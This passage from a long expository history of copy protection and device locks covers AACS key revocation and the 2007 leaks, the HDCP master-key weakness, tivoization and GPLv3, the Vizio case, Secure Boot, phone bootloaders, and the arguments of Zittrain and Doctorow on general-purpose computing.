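Revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, however many players exist. For 1,000 revoked players, that is at most 1,999 entries, or about 32 kilobytes of encrypted keys. Naor and colleagues compared their method with the one then used for DVD-Audio discs, which set aside 3 megabytes for revocation. In that space, the older method could revoke about 10,000 devices and theirs could revoke 250,000.

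Giving each player the right keys is difficult. Player 3 must be able to open an entry for "1–8 except 5" but not one for "1–8 except 3", and storing a separate key for every group it belongs to would take roughly as many keys as there are players. The licensing body therefore starts with a random number, called a label, at the top of the tree. A one-way function turns it into a label for each half, then for each pair and each single player. Anyone with a label can calculate the labels below it but not the one above. The key for "1–8 except 5" comes from the label of player 5.

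Player 3 receives the labels for 5–8, 1–2 and 4. From these it can calculate the label of every other player, but not its own, so it can never work out the key for "1–8 except 3". The licensing body repeats the process with fresh random numbers for the smaller branches that contain player 3, which adds two labels for 1–4 and one for 3–4. With one more key for discs that revoke nobody, the player stores seven. For n players the number is

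½(log₂n)² + ½log₂n + 1

For eight players, this gives 4.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7 keys each. For 2³⁰ players, it gives 450 + 15 + 1 = 466 keys each, or about 7.5 kilobytes, which even a cheap player can hold. Even if the owners of all the revoked players pooled their keys, they could not open a new disc.

### The leaks of 2006 and 2007

Attackers obtained keys without breaking this mathematics, by taking them from disc-playing programs on PCs, where the owner can watch the software run. Keys for individual discs began to appear online in December 2006. In February 2007 a hacker posted a more powerful key that he had found in his own player software. The Los Angeles Times (2007) identified WinDVD and PowerDVD as the programs with the security flaws. By April, attackers had extracted enough keys to decrypt every disc sold up to then, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated*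 (2007).

The licensing body, AACS LA, could not revoke the programs at once because its contracts promised manufacturers ninety days' notice, and immediate revocation would have stopped customers who had done nothing wrong from playing new films. In April it announced that it was expiring the old keys and that owners of the affected programs could get new ones through an online update. Without the update, new discs would not play. Jon Healey of the Los Angeles Times, quoted by the EFF, called this "a blunt instrument" because it affected all users of the two programs, whether or not they had copied anything.

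Lawyers for the licensing body also tried to suppress the key that the hacker had posted, a number written with 32 digits and letters, by sending Google and other companies letters claiming that web pages containing it violated the DMCA. Digg, a news site where readers voted on stories, removed posts about the number on legal advice. On 1 May 2007 its users filled the main page with the number, and that evening the company stopped deleting it. The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007) reports that a musician sang the number in a video played more than 45,000 times. Law professor Chris Sprigman told the reporter that people who spread the number might be breaking the law, but that suing thousands of them was unrealistic.

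The first discs to revoke the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May. Some customers received them early and confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had released an update on 17 May that could copy the new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until the licensing body had revoked the others. The licensing body could revoke that key too, but only after another ninety days' notice. Even if contracts required less notice, pressing and shipping new discs would take several weeks, and an attacker with several keys in reserve could release them one at a time.

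Revocation made the published number useless for new discs, but it could not protect discs already sold, because their Media Key Blocks were pressed into the plastic. The lawyers tried to suppress the number even though it was about to be revoked, because it would still open the entire existing catalogue and suppression was the only protection left for those films.

Revoking a key can make matters worse. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) describes an attacker who has cracked one player, keeps its keys secret and publishes only the keys for individual discs. Suppose 300 films are on sale and he has released keys for 30. If the licensing body revokes his player, it protects new films for a while, but he no longer has any reason to keep the player's keys secret and can expose the other 270. If it does nothing, he can keep publishing keys for each week's new releases. He will therefore try to publish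 just slowly enough that the licensing body does not revoke his player. Once the keys from the PC programs were public in 2007, the licensing body had little to lose by revoking them.

To revoke a player, the licensing body first has to know which player's keys have leaked. It can make test discs that only some players can open and see which of them the pirate program plays. If each test rules out half the suspects, 30 tests will find one player among a billion. But an attacker who publishes only the keys for individual discs gives the licensing body no program to test.

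Hardware players are harder to crack, and each has its own set of keys, so the licensing body can revoke one player's keys without affecting the others. A spokesman, Michael Ayers, made this point to reporters after hackers found a new attack using the HD DVD drive for Microsoft's Xbox 360, according to CDRinfo. But revoking one player's keys does not fix the flaw that exposed them, and anyone with another player of the same model can use the same method. The manufacturer then has to fix the whole model or let the licensing body disable it for every customer.

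AACS had many other defenses, but none could restore protection to a film that someone had already decrypted. A speaker at a Chaos Computer Club event counted four revocation mechanisms, three watermarking schemes and well over a dozen kinds of keys.

### HDCP and the leaked master key

AACS protects a film on the disc, while High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, protects the signal on the cable from the player to the television. According to Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, HDCP encrypts the picture to stop people from recording it from the cable, and lets each device check that the other has a license.

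Each device has a public and a private key, and the licensing body makes all the private keys from one secret table of numbers. In a toy version, the table is

| | |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |

A disc player has the public key (1, 2). The licensing body calculates the player's private key, (8, 13), from the rows of the table: 2×1 + 3×2 = 8 and 3×1 + 5×2 = 13. A television with the public key (3, 1) gets the private key (9, 14) in the same way. When the two connect, each combines its private key with the other's public key. The player gets 8×3 + 13×1 = 37, and the television gets 9×1 + 14×2 = 37. They now share a secret number for encrypting the film, although they have exchanged only their public keys.

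This is quick and needs very little circuitry, but because it uses only multiplication and addition, anyone who has both private keys can work backward. If the top row of the table is a and b, the player's key gives a + 2b = 8 and the television's gives 3a + b = 9, so a = 2 and b = 3. The bottom row follows in the same way. The attacker now has the master secret and can make keys for a device the licensing body does not know about. A device with the public key (2, 1) gets the private key (7, 11), and it and the genuine player both compute 29.

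The real table has 40 rows and 40 columns, so an attacker needs the keys of about 40 devices, as Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues warned in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. Because some sets of keys overlap too much to be useful, 40 random devices were enough only about 30% of the time in the paper's simulations, while 48 were enough 99.7% of the time. With suitable keys, a desktop computer could calculate the master secret in seconds. An attacker did not have to open a device, because the licensing body sold manufacturers 10,000 pairs of keys for $16,000.

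Devices that sent video over HDCP had to check a revocation list. The license allowed the licensing body to add a device to the list if its private key had leaked, or if the National Security Agency asked. But someone with the master secret can make a new key whenever the list bans the old one, choosing from about 138 billion valid public keys. Crosby and colleagues also described a device that repeats whatever public key it has just received, so that blocking it would mean blocking the legitimate device at the other end. Pooled keys from revoked devices compromise the whole system in HDCP, whereas pooled keys from revoked players are worthless in AACS.

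The designers had told Crosby and colleagues that HDCP had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic elements of a chip. The researchers estimated that standard cryptography would have needed fewer than 30,000, and recommended abandoning HDCP. The cryptographer Niels Ferguson had also found weaknesses but did not publish them because of the DMCA. Five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) reported no sign that the warning had changed Hollywood's plans.

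In September 2010 someone posted the HDCP master key on the internet. Intel confirmed on 16 September that the key was genuine and said it was investigating how anyone had obtained it, Silicon UK reported. The licensing body could not replace the master key without cutting off every television and player that already used HDCP. Later versions of HDCP, which 4K equipment uses, are based on standard cryptography.

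### Delay and deterrence

Intel did not consider HDCP finished. Its spokesman pointed out that an attacker would have to build the leaked key into hardware, and the company told reporters that several hundred licensed manufacturers would go on using HDCP and that it could use the DMCA against anyone selling a device to bypass it, according to TechSpot. This reply was reasonable, because few people would record from the cable when they could copy the disc with SlySoft's program. A two-hour high-definition film is about a terabyte of data when it leaves the player uncompressed, but at most 50 gigabytes on a Blu-ray disc.

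Defenders of copy protection make a broader version of this point, arguing that a lock can pay for itself if it holds for the first weeks of sales or stops ordinary customers from copying discs for their friends. The DVD supports them to some extent. Biddle and colleagues themselves wrote that DVDs with CSS had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", and the format kept selling after DeCSS. But a lock deters only people who would otherwise make the copy themselves. It does not affect someone who downloads a film that a stranger has unlocked, which fast home connections had made easy by the late 2000s. Locks also did not always hold for the first weeks of sales, since SlySoft's customers could copy the first discs with the new keys before those discs were officially on sale.

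Streaming has removed the slowest part of revocation, which was waiting for a factory to press new discs. Services such as Netflix use Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady or Apple's FairPlay, and the player has to request a key over the internet when a customer watches a film. If a device's keys have leaked, the service can refuse its next request. Many services also reserve their highest resolution for devices that keep their keys in protected hardware, so a key taken from a web browser's software unlocks only a lower-resolution copy. Still, unlocked copies of new films and series regularly reach piracy sites soon after release, because one successful attack is enough to make a copy that anyone can share.

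Most customers pay anyway. Biddle and colleagues had advised sellers to compete with the darknet on "convenience and low cost rather than additional security", and a subscription that starts a film in seconds roughly follows that advice. It is hard to say how much copy protection adds, because no big studio has tried streaming its films without it.

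## 1999–2026: TiVo, GPLv3 and locked bootloaders

A signature check can stop owners from changing the software on their machines, even when the software's license allows changes. This first became a public issue with TiVo, a video recorder that went on sale in 1999. It ran Linux, the operating system kernel that Linus Torvalds started in 1991. Linux is under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), which lets anyone use, change and distribute a program but requires distributors to offer the source code, the text that programmers edit, on the same terms. TiVo published its source code as required.

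According to *On tivoization and communities* by FSFLA, the Free Software Foundation's Latin American sister organization, the TiVo recorder's bootloader checked for a signature that only TiVo could make. If an owner edited the kernel's source code, compiled it and copied the result to the recorder's disk, TiVo's signature no longer matched the kernel. TiVo could still send out new versions. FSFE's *Tivoisation explained* traces the restrictions to at least the second generation of recorders, the Series2.

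The Free Software Foundation (FSF) named the practice "tivoization". The GNU Project, the FSF's software project, argues that a program locked in this way is not free, whatever the license on its source code, because a changed copy is useless on the machine it was written for. Linux Journal's *The Pet Peevo with TiVo* defended the company, arguing that it had never put its hardware under the GPL. Buyers could modify the box, it argued, but TiVo had no duty to make this easy. This was at least an arguable reading of version 2 of the GPL, so the FSF wrote a new version.

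### What GPLv3 requires

The FSF published GPLv3 on 29 June 2007, after four drafts and a year and a half of public consultation. Section 6 covers any "User Product", meaning anything people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, or anything made to be built into a home. Classification depends on the product's normal use, so a television is a User Product even if a company buys it for a meeting room. Doubtful cases count as User Products.

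The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) requires a manufacturer that sells or rents out a User Product containing GPLv3 software to supply "Installation Information" with the source code. This includes any methods, procedures and authorization keys an owner needs to install and run a changed version. The changed program's functioning must be "in no case prevented or interfered with solely because modification has been made".

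TiVo could have complied with GPLv3 without publishing the key it used for all its recorders. It could have given each recorder an additional, unique key and passed that key to the buyer, or let owners add their own keys. GPLv3 does not require a manufacturer to support or update a modified program. The manufacturer may also deny the device access to a network if the modification itself seriously harms the network or breaks its communication rules.

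The duty does not apply when nobody, including the manufacturer, can install a new version, for example because the program is in read-only memory. The FSF objected to manufacturers keeping a power they denied to the owner. But the exemption gives manufacturers a poor alternative to sharing control, which is to sell products whose security flaws nobody can fix.

Equipment made for businesses is also exempt. Earlier drafts had covered it, but the FSF found that some companies and governments wanted systems they could not alter themselves. In its *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007), the FSF still called barriers to modification always wrong, but explained that most of the locked devices were consumer electronics, whose buyers had too little market power to refuse the terms. A hospital buying a scanner can negotiate with the maker in a way that someone buying one video recorder cannot.

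### Why Linux stayed on version 2

Torvalds wanted people who improved Linux to share their improvements, and TiVo had done that. He did not think a software license should decide how a company designed its hardware. FSFLA called his position contradictory because he praised GPLv2 for making people give something back, and it argued that GPLv3's new terms could only strengthen that exchange. FSFLA's argument has some merit, since people have little reason to write improvements for a machine that won't run them.

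*GPLv2 and installation requirements* (Corbet, 2026) defends Torvalds's choice on practical grounds. It argues that if the kernel had required manufacturers to let owners install changed versions, much of the industry built on Linux might have left it and stopped paying programmers to work on it. Apple's behavior makes this plausible. For years it shipped a 2007 version of Bash, a program for typing commands, because later versions were under GPLv3, and in 2019 it replaced Bash as the default with a program under a more permissive license.

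Torvalds could hardly have changed the kernel's license alone anyway. Contributors keep the copyright in their code, most of which is under GPL version 2 only, so a change would have needed the consent of thousands of people. GPLv3 therefore never applied to the kernel that most manufacturers were locking.

### Vizio and the right to reinstall

Whether GPLv2 already contained some right to reinstall remained in dispute, and a lawsuit over televisions has put the question to a court. Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GPL, bought a Vizio television that ran Linux because it wanted to develop software for it that did not track viewers. It sued Vizio in California in October 2021, claiming that the company had not supplied the complete source code. Programmers who own the copyright usually bring such cases, but the Conservancy sued as a buyer with rights under the license.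 If it wins on that point, other buyers could bring similar suits.

FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy Vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reported that Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling on 4 December 2025 that Vizio had a duty to give the Software Freedom Conservancy the source code for its television. GPLv2 counts "the scripts used to control compilation and installation" as part of the source code, and the Conservancy had argued that these should let a person of ordinary skill reinstall the program on the same device with all its original features. On 23 December Leal ruled for Vizio on this point.

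In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), the Orange County Superior Court found that GPLv2 does not require Vizio to let owners reinstall modified software in a way that keeps the televisions working. The judge noted that the license could easily have included such a duty. Vizio had pointed out that version 3 does include one.

The Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never asked for a television that kept "functioning properly". It would accept a working Linux system without Vizio's own application or the keys for protected films. It argued that someone who replaces Windows with Linux on a laptop does not expect Microsoft Word to keep running.

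Corbet agrees that the judge did not decide whether Vizio must allow this more limited kind of installation, but he doubts that she would have ruled differently. Her order supports his doubt, because she wrote that the source code has to be usable "in other applications", which does not help someone who wants to change the television itself. Corbet also points out that the Conservancy's complaint describes benefits, such as removing the tracking, that owners could get only by running modified software on the set.

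The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts. The court took the trial off its January 2026 calendar because another case had run long, and the Software Freedom Conservancy later listed the trial for 10–19 August, according to Torque News. By September the Conservancy's case page gave the date only as "late 2026".

Manufacturers can let owners change a device's software and still keep some control. A Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's system, has a developer mode in which owners can install their own software but lose some features. A reader of Corbet's article described wireless access points from Sophos, a security company, that accept a published developer key once the owner has connected a cable and changed a setting. If the owner later reinstalls the normal software, it either reverses the setting or warns the administrator. Another reader, who had worked on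 potentially dangerous products, did not trust owners to test changes as thoroughly as her employers had. She suggested locking only the parts that could hurt someone, which would be sensible for a robot and would leave almost all of a television unlocked.

### Starting Linux with Microsoft's signature

PC owners could normally install any operating system they liked until Windows 8 brought UEFI Secure Boot to ordinary PCs in 2012. These PCs came with Microsoft's certificates, but manufacturers were unlikely to add a key for each of the many Linux distributions.

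The distributions solved this with the shim, a small program that Microsoft signs and that contains the distribution's own public key. The firmware uses Microsoft's certificate to check the shim. The shim then uses the distribution's key to check the full bootloader and the kernel, so the distribution can release a new kernel without asking Microsoft. Owners can add their own keys to a separate list that the shim also checks, and run a kernel they compiled themselves with Secure Boot still on. To add a key, they must confirm it at the keyboard during a restart, which malware cannot do.

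Microsoft signs a shim only after a public security review, according to Red Hat, which publishes a Linux distribution for businesses. Microsoft also refuses to sign programs under GPLv3, because someone might use that license to demand the signing key. GRUB 2, the bootloader that most distributions use, is under GPLv3, whereas the shim has a permissive license. In 2012 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, planned to drop GRUB 2 because it feared that a PC manufacturer's mistake might force it to hand over its own key. The FSF answered that Canonical would not have to hand over the key, and Canonical abandoned the plan.

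Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8 required PCs with Intel-type processors to let a person at the machine turn off Secure Boot and replace its keys. They prohibited both on devices with ARM processors, the type found in phones and tablets. Microsoft presented the ARM devices as finished products whose hardware and software belonged together.

This does not fully explain the difference, because a signature check protects an Intel PC in the same way. The PC market probably explains more of it. Many businesses still wanted to install Windows 7, which could not start with Secure Boot on, and Microsoft, with about nine-tenths of the market, risked an antitrust case if it shut out Linux. In tablets, it had almost no market share and no existing ARM customers to upset.

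Few people bought the ARM tablets, and in 2013 Microsoft took a $900 million charge, mainly for unsold stock. In 2016 researchers published a way to turn off Secure Boot on them, using a file that Microsoft had signed for its own testing and accidentally released. Windows laptops with ARM processors now generally let the owner turn Secure Boot off. Microsoft stopped requiring manufacturers of ordinary PCs to offer this option with Windows 10, though most still do.

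### What happened when the certificates expired

The Microsoft certificate behind the shims expired on 27 June 2026. Linux and Windows PCs could still start, because the UEFI standard expects firmware to ignore expiry dates when it checks a signature. Jagtap (2026) explained in *Secure Boot certificate changes in 2026* that expiry affected only the signing of new start-up software. In July, Lukoshko (2026) wrote in *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired* that users of AlmaLinux, another distribution, did not need to do anything right away.

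Future shims are a harder problem because Microsoft can now sign them only with its 2023 certificate, and a PC that has only the 2011 certificate it replaces will reject them. A PC that has only the new certificate will also reject shims signed only with the old one. In June, Red Hat released a shim with both signatures, which starts on machines with either certificate, but it could do so only because it obtained the older signature in time.

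Some PCs may never get the new certificate automatically. *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* warned that installing it could require a firmware update that the manufacturer might not issue. Linux users can receive new certificates through an update tool, fwupd, but a new key enrollment key from Microsoft must be signed with the manufacturer's platform key. If the manufacturer has closed or lost interest, nobody else can sign it. The security company Eclypsium points out that the PC then misses future revocations too.

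Owners of such a PC can usually add the certificate by hand or turn off Secure Boot. The option to turn it off helps people who want an unusual operating system, and it also lets other owners keep using a PC after companies stop maintaining their keys to it.

### Phones

Android phones run the Linux kernel, so their makers have to publish its source code under the same license that TiVo followed. Most makers also lock the bootloader, and no general rule like Microsoft's in 2012 requires them to let owners turn the lock off. Apple has never offered that option on the iPhone.

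On phones that can be unlocked, the owner typically turns on an option in the settings, connects the phone to a computer and confirms a command on the screen. The phone then erases its data and shows a warning whenever it starts. Google allows unlocking on its Pixel phones, except some that mobile carriers sell. Motorola and Fairphone allow it on many models, though the owner may first have to ask the company for a code.

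Other manufacturers have withdrawn or restricted bootloader unlocking. Huawei stopped issuing unlock codes in 2018, saying that it wanted to improve the user experience and avoid problems caused by replacement software. Samsung's American phones had lacked the option for years when the company removed it in the remaining markets with One UI 8, its 2025 version of Android. Xiaomi still lets some owners apply to unlock their phones, but since January 2025 it has limited each account to one phone a year.

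The security risks of an unlocked bootloader are reasons to keep it locked until the phone's owner asks, which manufacturers that allow unlocking already do. The usual argument is that someone with brief access to an unlocked phone could replace its operating system with one that records passwords. A dishonest shop could also install spyware before selling the phone, which is a real danger because a buyer who has never owned an Android phone may not know what the warning at start-up means. A thief gains little from the option to unlock the bootloader, since he has to get past the screen lock to turn it on, and unlocking then erases the phone's data.

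Samsung gave little public explanation for its change. Some commentators blamed European cybersecurity rules that took effect for wireless devices on 1 August 2025. Those rules require manufacturers to protect networks and personal data but do not expressly ban unlocking. Google and Fairphone still sell phones in Europe that owners can unlock. Commercial reasons are at least as likely. A phone that runs only the maker's system keeps the maker's apps and advertising, and its owner may have to replace it when the updates stop.

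Pixel owners can also change the system without giving up the signature check. After installing GrapheneOS, an independent, security-focused version of Android, the owner can store its public key in the phone and lock the bootloader again. The phone then boots only systems signed by GrapheneOS or Google, so a thief faces much the same obstacle as before. Some banking apps still won't run, because their developers accept only systems that Google has approved.

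## 2006–2012: the general case against locked-down computers

The Free Software Foundation objected to TiVo's lock because owners could not run changed versions of free software. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of internet law at Harvard and Oxford, worried more about how much customers loved their TiVos. In *The Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2006) warned that people tired of viruses might want all their computers to work like a TiVo, which would give companies and courts control over what those computers did.

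### Inventions from strangers

Zittrain called a technology "generative" if many unconnected people can use it to produce things its makers never planned. Such a technology saves effort, adapts to many tasks, and is easy to learn and to get hold of. Paper does well on all four counts. A child can use it, and people can write on it, fold it or wrap fish in it. A plowshare saves a lot of labor but has little use except planting.

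The PC is generative mainly because outsiders can write programs for it without the manufacturer's permission. By this test, it matters little whether owners can change the operating system. Zittrain counted Windows as highly generative, although its source code is secret, because outsiders can add almost any function by writing a new program.

He thought companies missed many useful inventions because they could not tell in advance what people would want. One of his examples was Skype, a program for free calls between PCs. Its founders started in August 2003 with $250,000 and needed no permission from a PC maker or a telephone company. eBay bought the business two years later for at least $2.5 billion.

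### Malware and the demand for appliances

A PC that can run useful programs from strangers can also run their viruses. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), a chapter of his later book, Zittrain described openness as the cause of both the PC's success and its likely failure. He treated malware as a real problem, not an excuse companies had invented to justify locks, and he criticized internet engineers for ignoring it.

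In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself onto between 1,000 and 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Engineers wrote patches and called for better professional ethics. These measures worked well enough through the 1990s, when most virus writers did it for fun and home PCs went online only for short periods. By 2003, broadband kept many PCs connected all day, and criminals could make money by sending spam through them. In an experiment that year, a researcher set up a PC that appeared to forward anyone's email. Spammers found it within ten hours, and 66 hours later they had tried to send 229,468 messages through it to about 3.4 million addresses.

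An owner who can install any software can be tricked into installing malware, so better programming at Microsoft would not have solved the problem. Zittrain therefore expected customers to choose appliances that run only what the seller allows, or PCs locked down in the same way. His 2008 book, *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, names iPods, iPhones, Xboxes and TiVos as the first wave of "tethered appliances", which only the vendor or its chosen partners can easily modify.

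The vendor can also modify locked-down computers after the sale. In January 2001, just before the Super Bowl, the satellite company DirecTV broadcast a signal that disabled the altered smartcards some viewers were using in their receivers. According to some reports, the signal rewrote the last few bytes on each card to read "Game Over".

DirecTV used this power to protect its own revenue, but a court can also order a company to use it. When the Supreme Court decided in 1984 whether Sony was liable for copying on its video recorders, nobody could realistically have collected the machines from people's homes. In August 2006, a Texas court ruling in a patent case brought by TiVo ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing receivers that customers already owned. An appeals court put the order on hold, and the companies settled in 2011. Zittrain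 also pointed out that a government could make Microsoft send an update that stopped DeCSS from running on Windows, much as antivirus software stops a virus. Hollings's bill had failed, but Zittrain thought customers' demand for security could produce many of the same controls without a law.

Zittrain's account of the danger has held up better than his account of the cause. People had other reasons to buy an iPhone or a TiVo, such as a touch screen or easy recording, so their popularity does not show that fear of malware drove the market. He also tended to describe computers as either open or closed. In *The End of the Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2009) called the open computing that began with the Apple II in 1977 "an anomaly". In *Dr. Generative* (2010), a friendly review of his book, James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm replied that no system is open at every level to every user. A household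 can own both a locked phone and an open PC, and what it loses depends on which tasks move to the phone.

### Wheels, cars and computers

Zittrain wanted a compromise between openness and control, but Doctorow thought most compromises would fail. In a talk at a hacker conference in Berlin in December 2011, he asked why legislators often pass sensible laws on other subjects they are not expert in but do so badly with computers. He thought they relied on a rule of thumb that works for nearly everything else.

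Legislators have learned to leave simple, general tools alone and to remove unwanted features from complicated products. Bank robbers use wheels to escape, but nobody proposes to regulate wheels, because no engineer can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers, and ordinary people need wheels too much to give them up. Asking for a ban on hands-free phones in cars is more reasonable, because a car without a phone still works as a car.

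A computer is as general as the wheel, and it has no film-copying part to remove. But it looks like a complicated product with separate features, such as a spreadsheet and film copying, so a legislator who asks for a computer that cannot copy films thinks this is like asking for a car without a phone.

Engineers can only approximate what the legislator asked for, by adding software that watches for the forbidden program and stops it. The owner may want to remove this software, so its makers design it to resist removal and often to hide. Doctorow therefore argued that copy protection always ends up resembling malware. His best example was Sony BMG, which put hidden software on six million music CDs. The software made Windows misreport which programs were running. He likewise expected attempts to control the internet to end in surveillance.

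Doctorow argued that the entertainment industry was only the first to ask for such controls, and a fairly weak one, because most legislators do not care much about copyright. He expected other industries and regulators to have more influence and better reasons. Radio rules, for example, had assumed that a device's frequencies were fixed in the factory, but a software-defined radio can change from a baby monitor into an air traffic transmitter when its owner loads a different program. Doctorow said the FCC had already asked for comments on whether to require trusted computing in such radios. He also mentioned self-driving cars, 3D printers (which New York and California have since passed laws about) and machines that assemble biological material.

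He shared some of these fears, saying that some programs "will even freak me out", and he could see why people would support limits. But he opposed the limits because he thought they would not stop determined people and would leave everyone else with computers that hid information from their owners.

### Who chooses the keys

The next year, Doctorow surprised some of his audience by speaking warmly of the TPM. *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* (Doctorow, 2012) described two ways to set one up. In "lockdown", the machine comes with keys that somebody else has chosen and will not start software without a matching signature. In "certainty", the owner chooses the keys, perhaps those of Ubuntu and the EFF, and the machine reports whether the software on its disk is signed with them. The owner then decides whether to run it. Doctorow thought certainty would matter more as people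 came to depend on computers in their cars and hearing aids.

On a PC, Secure Boot rather than the TPM blocks unapproved boot software, but his distinction is still a good one. A PC owner who replaces Microsoft's Secure Boot keys moves some way from lockdown toward certainty without changing the hardware.

Letting owners control their computers does not help people who use somebody else's. The Lower Merion school district, near Philadelphia, gave students laptops with hidden software that photographed them thousands of times, including at home while they slept. The district owned the laptops, so letting owners choose the software would not have prevented the spying. Many employers install their own certificates on company laptops, which lets them read traffic that the browser marks as secure, including an employee's messages to a doctor. Doctorow also imagined religious parents who pay for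 a child's cochlear implant and ask for software that filters out blasphemy.

Schoen's owner override had deliberately left employers in control of office PCs. Doctorow, who had managed company computers himself, agreed that users install malware and cause other trouble. But he recalled that employees had brought the first PCs and spreadsheet programs into offices against company rules, because they knew what their work required better than the IT department did. He also thought employees had a right to some privacy on a laptop they were expected to use at home.

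He proposed a "user override" and used an internet café as an example. A customer presses a combination of keys, and a small bootloader that both the customer and the café can trust encrypts the café's operating system and suspends it. The customer then starts a different system from a USB stick. When the customer finishes, the bootloader deletes their working files and restores the café's system. Neither side can spy on the other or leave malware behind, unless someone finds a way around the bootloader.

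This works well for a café, but a child could use the same keys to escape a parent's filter, even a justified one. It also does little for someone who leases an artificial leg. If the lender can switch the leg off remotely, it has great power over the customer, but without that power it may refuse to deal with poor people. Doctorow said he did not know how to solve this.

### When a partial restriction is enough

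Doctorow showed that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones, but a regulator may not need one. A manufacturer can build a machine that runs only approved programs, as games consoles do, and a legislator worried about a particular device may accept that its owners can't run anything else.

Even a lock that some people break can prevent a lot of harm. If a million people own software-defined radios and one in a thousand removes the lock, only 1,000 radios can transmit on aircraft frequencies, instead of a million. Copy protection on a film fails once one person breaks it, because everyone else can use the unlocked copy. The radio lock would fail in the same way if someone published an unlocking tool that anyone could use. This does happen, but some locks need a separate hardware attack on each device. If a single misuse could start an epidemic, 1,000 unlocked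 machines would be far too many. The history of copy protection is therefore a good guide to harms that need only one success, but not to harms that grow with the number of people who break the rule.

Doctorow also argued in 2012 that such locks always break almost immediately because they depend on keeping something secret from the owner. That is true of a disc player, but a locked bootloader contains only the manufacturer's public key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it and has to find a flaw in the code or hardware instead. People do find such flaws, but the manufacturer can often fix them in later models, so a bootloader's lock may last much longer than a film's.

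He allowed for one possible exception. Aviation and nuclear regulators will want the final say over the software in airliners and reactors, and he thought this might be tolerable because these industries already accept surprise inspections and strict reporting. But he gave no reason to think a lock on an airliner would be harder to break than one on a car, so his objection to locking cars must depend on the side effects of the locks.

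That part of his argument applies to partial restrictions too. Any such lock needs a component that the owner cannot remove, and an attacker who takes over that component can do things the owner cannot detect. A control built for one purpose may also be used for another. The case for a lock on radios then depends on how many accidents it would prevent and how much power it would give to whoever holds the keys, and the impossibility of a perfect lock does not settle either question.

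### Users who cannot judge software

Defenders of locked machines reply that most people cannot tell a safe program from a dangerous one, so a free choice mainly helps criminals. Zittrain largely agreed with them. When Windows XP could not verify a program's publisher, it asked, "Are you sure you want to run this software?" A user who wanted the program had no sensible way to answer. He wrote that "some limits are inevitable" and looked for ones that would not create a new gatekeeper:

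- Users could let an adviser of their choice configure the PC. He suggested Microsoft, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader or a public-interest group.
- PCs could share information about how many machines run a program and how well those machines work. A cautious user might wait before installing something that did not exist last week and is suddenly popular.
- A PC could have a physical switch between a green mode for approved software and a red mode for everything else, with valuable files kept in green.
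- The law could make companies that screen software more responsible for failures, so that control over a machine would come with a cost.

Zittrain saw problems with the switch. Somebody would still have to decide which programs were green, and employers might offer only green machines.

Doctorow's "certainty" is a similar answer, since an owner who trusts the EFF's signature does not have to examine the code. He added that the person at the machine often knows something about the situation that the programmer could not have foreseen. That argument is convincing for an office worker who needs a better spreadsheet, but less so for someone who has just received an unfamiliar attachment. A fraudster can also persuade people to trust the wrong adviser. Even so, an adviser has less power than a manufacturer because the owner can replace the adviser but not the manufacturer.

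### Doctorow's later versions

Doctorow's *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby* (2024) returns to the TPM and the two overrides, and mocks a security system that treats the computer's owner as an attacker. On his blog, Pluralistic, he has granted that remote attestation could help detect compromised computers and keep them off networks. He objects that it relies on a sealed controller that the user can neither disable nor detect, and asks why anyone should trust the companies that make the controller.

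In late October 2025 he restated the main argument in Pluralistic's *The internet was made for privacy*. He wrote that nobody can build a machine that is "Turing-complete minus one", meaning it can run every program except one, and compared this to making a knife that cuts only in beneficial ways. He added that nobody can make a computer that runs only what its manufacturer has authorized, and that "all we can do" is make it a crime for owners to change their machines.

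This goes further than the evidence allows, because a signature check stops most owners whether or not the law forbids breaking it. But it does show that his emphasis has shifted from why the locks would fail, which took up much of his 2011 talk, to the law that protects them, which his campaign in Canada also targets. He now makes the same kind of argument about privacy. He wrote in the 2025 post that encryption could have protected people from companies as well as from criminals, but that governments tolerated commercial surveillance because they wanted the data themselves. The same post announced *Unauthorized Bread*, a children's graphic novel due in 2026, which he adapted from his story about refugees and toasters with DRM.

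## 2007–2026: app stores and lists of permitted software

When the iPhone went on sale in June 2007, it ran only Apple's programs, and Apple told outside developers to write websites instead. A year later it opened the App Store, where they could offer programs that Apple had approved. This rule is an allowlist, whereas PCs had mostly relied on blocklists of known malware. Zittrain had predicted that customers would accept this kind of control, and they did, although the locked phone attracted far more innovation from outside developers than one would expect from his theory.

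### What each kind of list gets wrong

A blocklist fails on new programs, because nobody has examined them yet. Criminals can also test a program against popular antivirus products before releasing it, and change it until none of them detects it. An allowlist stops most new malware, but it also stops every harmless program that the gatekeeper rejected or never received.

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 programs are malicious. A scanner catches 99% of the malicious programs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 990 malicious programs and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten out of eleven warnings are false.

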